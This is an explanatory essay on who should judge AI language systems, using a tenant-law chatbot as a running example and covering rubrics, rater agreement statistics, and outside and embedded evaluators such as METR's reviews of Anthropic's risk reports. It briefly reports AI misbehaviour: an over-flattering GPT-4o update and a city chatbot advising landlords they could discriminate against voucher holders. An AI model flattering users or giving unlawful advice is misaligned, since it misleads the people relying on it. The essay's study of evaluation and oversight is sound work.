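# Who should judge AI systems: developers, experts, crowd workers, users and affected communities

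## What an AI evaluation asks of people, and which people it can ask

An AI language system is a program that produces text in response to text, such as a chatbot, a translator or a tool that summarises medical notes. An evaluation is a planned test of what such a system does, how well it does it, or what harm it may cause. Companies run evaluations before releasing a system, buyers before paying for one, and researchers to compare systems. Some evaluations use an answer key, like a school exam. In others, people called raters read the outputs and score or label them. Either way, somebody has to decide what counts as a good output, and people in the field disagree about whether that should be the engineers who built the system, professionals in the subject, members of the public who are paid to rate outputs, or the people who will live with the results.

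Nobody can judge whether a model is good without knowing who will use it and for what. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares this to judging a glass, which should not break if it is for a toddler but should impress if it is for serving wine to one's boss.

WUSF's *This AI chatbot helps renters know their rights* (2026) describes Bailey B., a Florida chatbot that answers tenants' questions about eviction notices, repairs and deposits and drafts a few basic legal documents. A legal aid organisation about to put a similar chatbot online would want to know whether it is good enough.

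### Six steps from a vague worry to a decision

The organisation first has to define the quality it cares about. Hagan, in *Measuring What Matters*, had 46 community members try out AI legal tools and asked 21 legal professionals to rank possible criteria, and concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. The statement "Your landlord is violating tenant laws" can be true without telling the tenant what to do next. Developers often skip this step of defining quality. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or study text-generating systems and surveyed 61. Of those surveyed, 77% said that one goal of their evaluations was to report results in a paper, and one interviewee said, "usually I try not to think about [users]". The sample was small and heavy on researchers, and the study predates the chatbot boom, so it is better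 evidence that developers skip this step than of how many do so now.

Someone then has to set the criteria, usually in a rubric, a written list that often assigns points. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* started with 22 candidate criteria for judging a legal answer, including plain language, empathy, correct deadlines and a disclaimer telling the person to speak to a lawyer. Hagan, who directs the lab, found that heavy warnings can discourage people from acting, and most people who look for legal help online have no lawyer to consult. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to decide whether to add or deduct a point for that disclaimer.

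The choice of criteria can change which system wins. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested five versions of a system that answers questions about tenancy law in New South Wales, Australia. Two versions tied on accuracy, at 83.7% of 300 questions. Two legal experts also judged the answers by a stricter standard, under which a single serious error fails an answer however good the rest is. Serious errors included law from the wrong jurisdiction, an invented citation, and a direct answer where the system should have asked for a missing fact. By that standard, one of the tied versions passed on 72% of questions and the other on 78%. That gap is only 18 answers, but the difference between the two measures is clearer across all five versions. From the weakest version to the strongest, accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, while the strict pass rate rose from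 58.7% to 82.3%.

Then somebody picks the test cases. A housing lawyer who writes practice questions will probably include the date on the eviction notice. A frightened tenant may leave it out, and the chatbot has to respond to the tenant's version. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) takes its scenarios from 65 American court cases in which judges had found that someone was practising law without authorisation. This is a clever way to use the courts' judgement, though it limits the test to the kinds of trouble that end up in court.

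When people ask who judges an AI system, most are thinking of the scoring step. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 34% of respondents always or often used crowdsourcing and 25% sought out expert judges. 77% regularly read the outputs themselves, but only 38% of those followed a formal method. Automatic scoring also depends on people, because somebody has to write the answer key.

After scoring, an aggregation rule turns the many ratings into one result. Suppose two tenants pass an answer and a lawyer fails it because it gives the wrong deadline for replying to the court. The answer passes under a majority vote but fails if the lawyer has a veto. Even a plain percentage of correct answers involves a similar choice, because it counts every error equally. Wrongly telling a tenant to leave counts the same as wrongly telling her to stay, though the consequences for her may be very different.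 Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed 200 research papers and found that most of the frequently used metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error.

Last, somebody decides what to do about the findings. New York City has made this decision twice about the same chatbot, with opposite results. The city built the bot for business owners, including landlords. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, it suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the bot online, according to Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut it down. TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is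 set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot* lists the stated reasons as unreliable guidance and a cost of around half a million dollars, at a time when the city had a $12 billion budget gap. Both mayors knew that the bot gave bad advice, but the reporters' tests could not determine how much bad advice a city should tolerate, or at what price.

### Separating the idea from the instrument

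Social scientists have had a version of this problem for decades, because they measure things like democracy and ideology that nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science.

The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word, such as "safe" for the tenant chatbot. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things a person can observe. For example, an answer might count as safe if it states every deadline correctly, asks for any missing fact that would change the advice, and warns of eviction wherever it suggests a step that could lead to it. The definition must also specify how these parts combine. The measurement instrument is everything used to apply the definition, including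 the guidelines for raters, the choice of raters, the scoring form and the aggregation rule. The measurement is the result, for instance that 78% of the answers were safe.

The practical benefit is that people can argue separately about whether the definition captures what matters (the conceptual debate) and whether the instrument matches the definition (the operational debate). Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from the word to the instrument, without writing a definition in between. The choice of meaning is then made in code and annotation guidelines, where a tenant or a policymaker is unlikely to find it, whereas a tenant could read a definition in ordinary prose and object to it.

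Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A team might define it through linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Members of the groups in question might reply that the list is incomplete, because calling disabled people "inspirational" can demean them too. An engineer would not discover that omission by checking the code. Without an explicit definition, whoever does the scoring has to decide what counts. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, whose crowd workers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, including whether a true generalisation about a group can be one.

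This position paper relies on argument and examples, and contains no experiment in which wider participation produced a better measurement. It also doesn't settle whose definition of "safe" should prevail when a tenant and a landlord disagree. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that the operational debate remains hard to enter for anyone without technical training. Still, some of the most consequential choices come early, and the framework opens those to wider participation.

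### The people available, and the roles they can take

| Group | Who they are | For the tenant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The people and companies that build the system | The vendor's engineers |
| Outside evaluators, or third parties | People or bodies that test a system and are not part of the company that built it | Reporters, a university laboratory |
| Domain experts | People with recognised training or practice in the field an output is about | Housing lawyers |
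| Crowd workers | People whom an online platform recruits and pays to do short rating tasks | Adults with no particular link to housing law |
| Users | People who operate the system for their own purposes | Tenants who type in questions |
| Affected communities | People who share a condition, identity or situation and bear the system's consequences, whether or not they use it | Renters at risk of eviction |
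| AI judges | AI models that score another model's outputs in place of a person | A second model with a copy of the rubric |

The groups overlap. A housing lawyer may rent her flat, and a crowd worker may have an eviction notice on the table.

People in these groups can design a system, use it, or evaluate it. *Translational NLP* (Newman-Griffis, Lehman and colleagues, 2021) describes what different people bring to a language tool. Technical researchers bring methods and skill with data. Subject experts know which information matters and what an output means in their field. End users bring the priorities and constraints of the place where the tool has to work. One person can fill several roles. In *Balancing Expertise* (Chiu, Luo and DiSalvo), for example, legal experts and tenants helped design a web tool for eviction defence. This is participatory design, in which the people a system is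 for help shape it.

Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* that most evaluation tools require a computer science background and mainly target the engineers who build models. As a result, the people who know most about what it is like to depend on a system are often the least equipped to test it.

### Four grounds for giving someone the judgement

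There are roughly four reasons to choose one person over another as a judge. The first is competence, or knowledge of the subject. The second is a stake in the outcome, because the person will bear the consequences. The third is independence, because a judge with nothing to gain from a particular result is easier to believe. The fourth is responsibility, which belongs to whoever will have to answer for the system if it goes wrong.

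Four different parties have some claim to decide whether the chatbot should tell a tenant with a broken boiler that she may withhold her rent. Hagan explains that many American states allow this, but landlords often respond by starting eviction proceedings, and tenants who miss a procedural step often lose. A housing lawyer has the competence to judge the advice, having seen how these cases end. Tenants have a stake in it, since they are the ones who will lose the flat or go on living in the cold, although landlords have a stake as well. An outside evaluator with no ties to the vendor, the lawyers or either side of the lease has the independence. The legal aid organisation has the responsibility, because it chose to offer the chatbot to the public.

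The grounds can also conflict. Stake and independence are close to opposites, because whatever gives a tenant a claim to be heard also gives her a reason to prefer one result. Competent judges can have an interest in the result too. Escher and colleagues, who want the legal profession to respond to chatbots, report that the rules against unauthorised practice also restrict competition, and that lawyers start complaints under those rules more often than consumers do. A lawyer who rates a free legal chatbot poorly may be right, but may also stand to lose from its success. That is a reason not to leave the final decision to lawyers alone, but it doesn't justify excluding them, since few other people can spot a misstated rule.

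Responsibility is the hardest of the four to determine. A licensed lawyer owes duties of competence, loyalty and confidentiality, and a client can sue for malpractice. Escher and colleagues point out that none of this applies to a chatbot. In a pending case brought by an insurer, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and so cannot practise law. Meanwhile, companies decide how their chatbots handle legal questions. In its 2023 written principles, Anthropic told its chatbot to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice; in the 2026 version, it likens the chatbot to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The newer policy may serve people better, but Escher and colleagues object that a company has moved a boundary that courts and bar authorities used to draw.

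### Fact, professional standard, taste and acceptable harm

Part of the quarrel over who should judge comes from treating every rating as the same sort of question.

Some evaluation questions are factual. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes questions about housing law, such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant for endangering property. The statute determines the answer, so a rater who disagrees with it is wrong.

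Judging an AI system against a professional standard requires knowing what a competent practitioner would have done. Escher and colleagues had four attorneys each review ten chatbot conversations in their own field, and the attorneys objected that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts before advising. No statute lists those facts, and the standard comes from the practice of the profession, so practitioners are the natural people to ask, although they can disagree.

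On matters of taste, such as whether an answer should be brisk or warm, no one is a much better judge than the reader.

Questions of acceptable harm are about which risks are worth taking, and for whom. Suppose that telling tenants about the right to withhold rent gets repairs done for many of them but gets a few evicted. A lawyer can estimate both numbers, but her training does not tell her how many repairs are worth one eviction. What counts as harm can also vary. Jabbour and colleagues note that people's sense of what is offensive differs with age, gender, values and experience.

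A single rubric line can mix all of these. To judge whether "the answer is helpful", one rater may check the law, another may consider whether a careful adviser would have wanted more facts, and another may react to the tone. People can also disagree about how to sort these judgments. A lawyer may see "speak to a lawyer first" as a professional standard, while a tenant who can't afford a lawyer sees it as a decision about who bears the risk.

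### What agreement between raters can and cannot tell an evaluator

When several people rate the same outputs, researchers usually report an agreement statistic, which measures how much more the raters agree than they would by chance. The correction for chance matters because two careless raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time.

Suppose two raters each read the same 100 answers from the tenant chatbot. Each accepts 70 and rejects 30. They give the same verdict on 80 answers: both accept 60 and both reject 20. Raw agreement is therefore 0.80. Had each rater handed out her 70 acceptances at random, both would accept an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both would reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar of these statistics, is

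κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It can handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Here the raters disagree on 20% of the answers. Their 200 verdicts include 140 acceptances and 60 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability 0.422. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.422, or 0.53, almost the same as kappa. However, Artstein and Poesio warn in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted measures like alpha are harder to interpret.

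A value of 0.52 is "moderate" by a common convention, though James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, stresses that not everyone accepts such cut-offs. The two legal experts in the New South Wales study averaged 0.78.

A low kappa shows that the ratings depend a good deal on who gave them, but not why. James lists unclear instructions, poor training, ambiguous material and real differences of view among the possible causes. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators applied one criterion to the same 30 outputs; one marked a single output as below target and another marked 13. The researchers traced the gap to different readings of the rubric, which a clearer rubric might fix. But if the tenant raters disagree over whether an answer should mention withholding rent at all, better wording won't help, and pressing them to agree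 would only hide a disagreement about acceptable harm.

Kappa can also be low when raters hardly ever differ. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of raters gave identical scores 97.05% of the time on one measure, but kappa was −0.01 because nearly every conversation got full marks. Safety ratings are often lopsided in the same way, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also includes raw agreement. In the tenant example, if each rater had accepted 90 answers and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would be −0.11. That negative kappa would reflect a real problem, because the two raters would never reject the same answer, and bad answers are the ones the legal aid organisation most needs to find. Adding harder test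 questions is probably the remedy to try before replacing the raters.

James notes that high agreement establishes consistency, not correctness, and that a group of similar experts may agree closely while sharing the same biases. Two lawyers could pass exactly the same answers, all of them legally sound, and reach a kappa of 1 without noticing that most tenants can't understand those answers.

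## Developers and outside evaluators: access and independence

The legal aid organisation could ask the vendor of its tenant chatbot how good the product is, or it could ask an outside evaluator. The vendor knows far more about the chatbot but wants to sell it. An outsider has less reason to exaggerate its quality, but may have no access beyond the chat window. Much of the debate about developers and outside evaluators is over whether anyone can have both the vendor's knowledge and an outsider's independence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, began trying to combine the two by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

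### What developers can see and fix

Developers can see things that nobody else can. The vendor's engineers know which statutes and court forms went into the chatbot, how its earlier versions failed, and what thousands of tenants have typed into it, while a reporter who tries fifty questions sees only the fifty answers. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, point out that outsiders may know little about a system's inner workings, perhaps because of trade secrecy laws, and may therefore miss the component that causes the harm. Outsiders also tend to start late, because unless the company gives them access before release, they can only test a system that people are already using and that may already have hurt somebody.

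Outside evaluators can't learn everything by questioning a chatbot. Their questions won't reveal how much electricity its training used, or how the company treated the workers who read abusive text so that the model would learn to avoid it. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) conclude that only developers can report with authority on where the training data came from, what the system cost, what infrastructure it needed, and those workers' conditions.

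Developers can also fix the problems they find. Reporters could publish the bad advice that New York City's chatbot gave but couldn't correct it, whereas OpenAI withdrew an over-flattering update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025. If a product goes wrong, people will blame, and perhaps sue, the company that released it. Anthropic accepts in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that outside evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

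Hardly anyone disputes that this is a good argument for developers to test their own systems early and often, but it is a weaker one for everyone else to accept the results without checking them.

### What outsiders add

The European think tank interface says in a position statement that a company relying only on internal assessment is writing its own exam and then marking it. It argues that general-purpose AI models should need an outside assessment before they go on sale in the European Union, as syringes and boilers do. The comparison holds only in part, because a boiler inspector knows what a boiler has to withstand, while evaluators of AI models have much less to guide them. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what evaluators inside a company should have access to or how they should report their findings.

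Supporters of outside evaluation want different things from it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes one use of outsiders as filling gaps in a developer's own testing. They bring specialised knowledge or extra staff at busy times, and their role is more to design tests the company requests than to check its claims about safety. The company still chooses what to ask. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties nonprofit, calls for credible assessors who are reasonably disinterested in the result and face no limits on what they investigate or how they describe it. The Center argues that companies need this outside pressure before they will give some risks enough priority.

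Even a well-meaning company can make mistakes that an outsider will catch. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, reviewed that argument using non-public material from Anthropic. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions. It still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. A company's own staff may find it hard to tell their managers that a conclusion is right but the argument for it is inadequate.

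### What each side publishes

Reuel and colleagues tried to measure how much developers and outsiders tell the public about the social effects of AI models. They gathered 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 mixed a developer's results for its own models with results for other companies' models.

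The researchers looked for seven topics: stereotypes and other bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. They scored the reporting on each topic from 0 to 3. For example, a report that never mentions bias gets 0, and one with only a general statement such as "We check for bias" gets 1. A report that gives a result on a named test, but little about how the developer ran it, gets 2. A 3 requires enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

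On average developers scored 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap appeared in all seven topics.

That comparison favours outside evaluators because of how the sample was chosen. The researchers found outside papers by searching for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a topic, kept only the peer-reviewed ones, and added public leaderboards. Outside papers are therefore included because they report an evaluation, while a developer's report is included because the developer released a model, whether or not it tested anything relevant. Suppose a developer and a university each run the same excellent test for stereotyping and describe it fully. Both score 3 on bias, but if the developer's report covers nothing else, it also scores 0 on the other six topics, for an average of 0.43. The university isn't scored on the topics its paper leaves out. If outsiders were given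 a zero for each topic they left out, their average could hardly reach 2.64. The study's statistical model accounts for factors such as year and type of organisation, but it can't include all the outsiders who published nothing.

The developers' average of 0.77 is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. The study also gives 0.77 as the average for academic developers alone, and ranks them above companies and non-profits, which both average 0.56. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models in each quarter gives about 0.56 for all 186 release reports. Perhaps the 0.77 also includes what developers published after release, but either average reflects poorly on them.

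A more basic limit is that the score measures how fully a test is described, not how sound it is, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A badly designed test gets a 3 if its designers describe it at length, and a careful internal test gets a 0 if the company keeps it private. The scores are therefore good evidence that the public can learn little from release reports, but poor evidence of how carefully companies test.

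Comparing developers with their own past avoids the sampling problem and makes the findings harder to dismiss. The average score for reporting environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Companies evidently know how to report this, because some used to do it. Meta reported fully on bias for its earlier language models but mentioned it only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Across the industry, bias reporting declined less steadily, and the average recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter covered, from 0.32 in the quarter before.

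To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, and few people outside Europe and North America took part. Still, the interviewees were insiders criticizing their own industry, with no obvious reason to make things up. They also said that good methods don't exist for several of the topics, so some gaps have more innocent causes.

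Outsiders can't fill every gap that developers leave. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) included anything about data and moderation labour, and third parties hardly covered it either. An outsider can test a model for stereotypes with only access to the model, but needs the company's records to find out how many labellers it hired and in which countries. On energy use, one interviewee said that some firms that rent out computing power won't even disclose the data centre's postcode.

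Outside evaluators also neglect some systems. They mostly test famous models, especially American ones, followed by Chinese ones. The study covers general-purpose models, not the products that other companies build on them, so it would not have included the tenant chatbot. Probably no professor will test that chatbot unprompted, so a legal aid organisation that wants an outside opinion will have to arrange one.

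### Why product teams seldom reach the people affected

Madaio and colleagues studied an earlier stage, when product teams are still deciding what to test. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, whose products included chatbots, text prediction, meeting summaries and fraud detection. They interviewed a manager from each team, then took seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops. In the workshops, the teams planned an evaluation that scores a system separately for different groups of people, so that a good average can't hide poor service to one group.

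The teams struggled to choose a measure, decide which groups mattered most, and get data about them. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, or with experts in the relevant field. Business priorities led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. The push to release products in many places at once added to the difficulty, because a team in one country may not know who is marginalised in another.

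The people who buy an AI system are often not the people it affects. A bank buys fraud detection software, for example, but the person whose card gets blocked is a shopper. The tenant chatbot's vendor will hear from the legal aid organisation that signs the contract. It will hear much less from a tenant who followed the chatbot's advice and lost her flat, because she has more urgent things to do than report a fault.

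The researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning between the two workshop sessions, which were two to six weeks apart. None of the teams discussed the subject in that time, although some had other fairness work under way. The participants had volunteered for a study of fairness, some through message boards on the topic, so the average team probably does less. The study is from 2022, and most of the teams worked on language products at a handful of companies, so it is better evidence of how this neglect happens than of how common it is today.

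Companies can partly solve the problem without outsiders. Madaio and colleagues describe a proposal for internal auditors, who work for the company but not for the team that built the system. These auditors can see the records and test the system before release. But they still depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and their job doesn't put them in touch with tenants. Outside evaluators, such as a university laboratory, may have no more contact with tenants or the housing court than the vendor does.

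### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's, but belongs to another organisation. Anthropic's reasoning, given in its Accenture announcement, is that such an evaluator can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to staff directly. If the arrangement works, it removes the two handicaps that Madaio and colleagues identified, not knowing the system's inner workings and arriving late.

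The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first partner under this scheme in September 2026. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

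In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Trusted outsiders are supposed to read the unpublished material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, cautioned in the EconoTimes article that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

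OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

Publication seems to have been the hardest part of these arrangements to negotiate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A few weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from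 working at a second at the same time. Another source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

The terms of outside evaluation have changed quickly, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review. Misalignment here means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

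| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, under the older terms | Anthropic's internal version of its risk report | Block publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Internal data, tools and staff, much as an employee would | Require some redactions, but not block publication |
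| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, presents the lack of a company veto over the evaluators' reports as the main news. This matters because a company with a veto can suppress a bad review without anyone learning that it existed. But a company without one may still be able to remove most of the information a reader would need to check a report.

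### What METR found, and what readers can check

METR's team spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to late October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

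METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and its estimate from Anthropic's main index of test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

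METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote on the same subject in August, and judges that the public report understated the acceleration. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the two versions as well. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. It thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

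Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a factor of two, as well as the company's own doubts. A reader could easily have concluded that a factor of two was still some distance off. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody could have made this criticism from the public version alone, which is a good reason to give outsiders access.

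Readers outside the company are in a weaker position. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is especially unfortunate that other researchers can't examine it themselves.

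An earlier exercise had fewer problems of this kind. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, none of the four held back additional information important to the conclusions. Deeper access could plausibly lead to heavier redaction, since a company will want to remove more when an evaluator has seen more of its secrets, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

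### Conditions for independence, and an objection

In September 2026, before the METR and OpenAI arrangements became public, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) from AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that evaluate AI. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and several people who run evaluation organisations and would presumably gain work if companies took their advice.

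They set five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- **Several points of view.** Companies take in more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them publish their disagreements.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction has a time limit and a short list of permitted reasons.
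- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not punish evaluators, through lawsuits or loss of funding, for unflattering conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments would see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

These conditions are hard to apply to the actual arrangements. One permitted reason for redaction is to protect critical interests in intellectual property. Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up its competitors, arguably fits. If so, a company could satisfy the Forum on this point and still remove most of the best evidence. It is also unclear whether Accenture meets the first condition. Accenture helps businesses and governments in many industries adopt AI, and whether it has "other significant commercial business" with Anthropic depends on how much of that work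 involves Anthropic's models.

The Forum has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which includes a checklist where evaluators record their terms and possible conflicts of interest. The letter's signatories cite its early use by METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who has been tracing the funding of AI research, doubts that the Forum's members are independent. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then worked for a philanthropic funder. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if a charity with ties to BP and Shell paid for those companies' inspectors.

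He expects critics to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that individual motives don't matter, because the public has to be able to trust the structure. He uses METR's own test for conflicts of interest: whether a reasonable person who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

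People involved in the Forum's project replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that its employment question covers only whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation. That leaves out people who have just left, have recently finished a consulting job, or are hoping for an offer. Scientific journals commonly ask about the past few years, and *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No".

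His source for that example is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR had told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it to. That counts in METR's favour, but it also supports his complaint about the checklist, because a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered the same question truthfully without mentioning the job.

Bak-Coleman also found a gap in AEF-1 concerning competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim it does. For comparison, he cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not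 vote on recommendations affected by that tie.

Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist, but not that they have softened any particular evaluation. METR's reviews of Anthropic are some evidence that they have not, since METR publicly faulted the company's reasoning in May and its candour in November. But both reviews were tolerable for Anthropic because METR agreed each time that the risk was low. A review that gave a company reason to delay an important model would be a harder test, because the evaluator would have to weigh its findings against the chance that the company would not invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not solve this problem. Funding from a common pool or a government, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would make evaluators less financially dependent on the companies they review, but companies that choose their own evaluators could still drop a critical one.

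Some of these gaps look fairly easy to close. A checklist could cover the past four years and pending job offers. But excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would rule out many of the people who understand these models, because they learned about them at the companies that build them.

### Which harms get examined, and what the law requires

An independent evaluator can still spend its time on questions that matter little to most of the people who use AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The warning comes from sympathetic critics, since one of the paper's writers, Miranda Bogen, also signed the Forum's letter.

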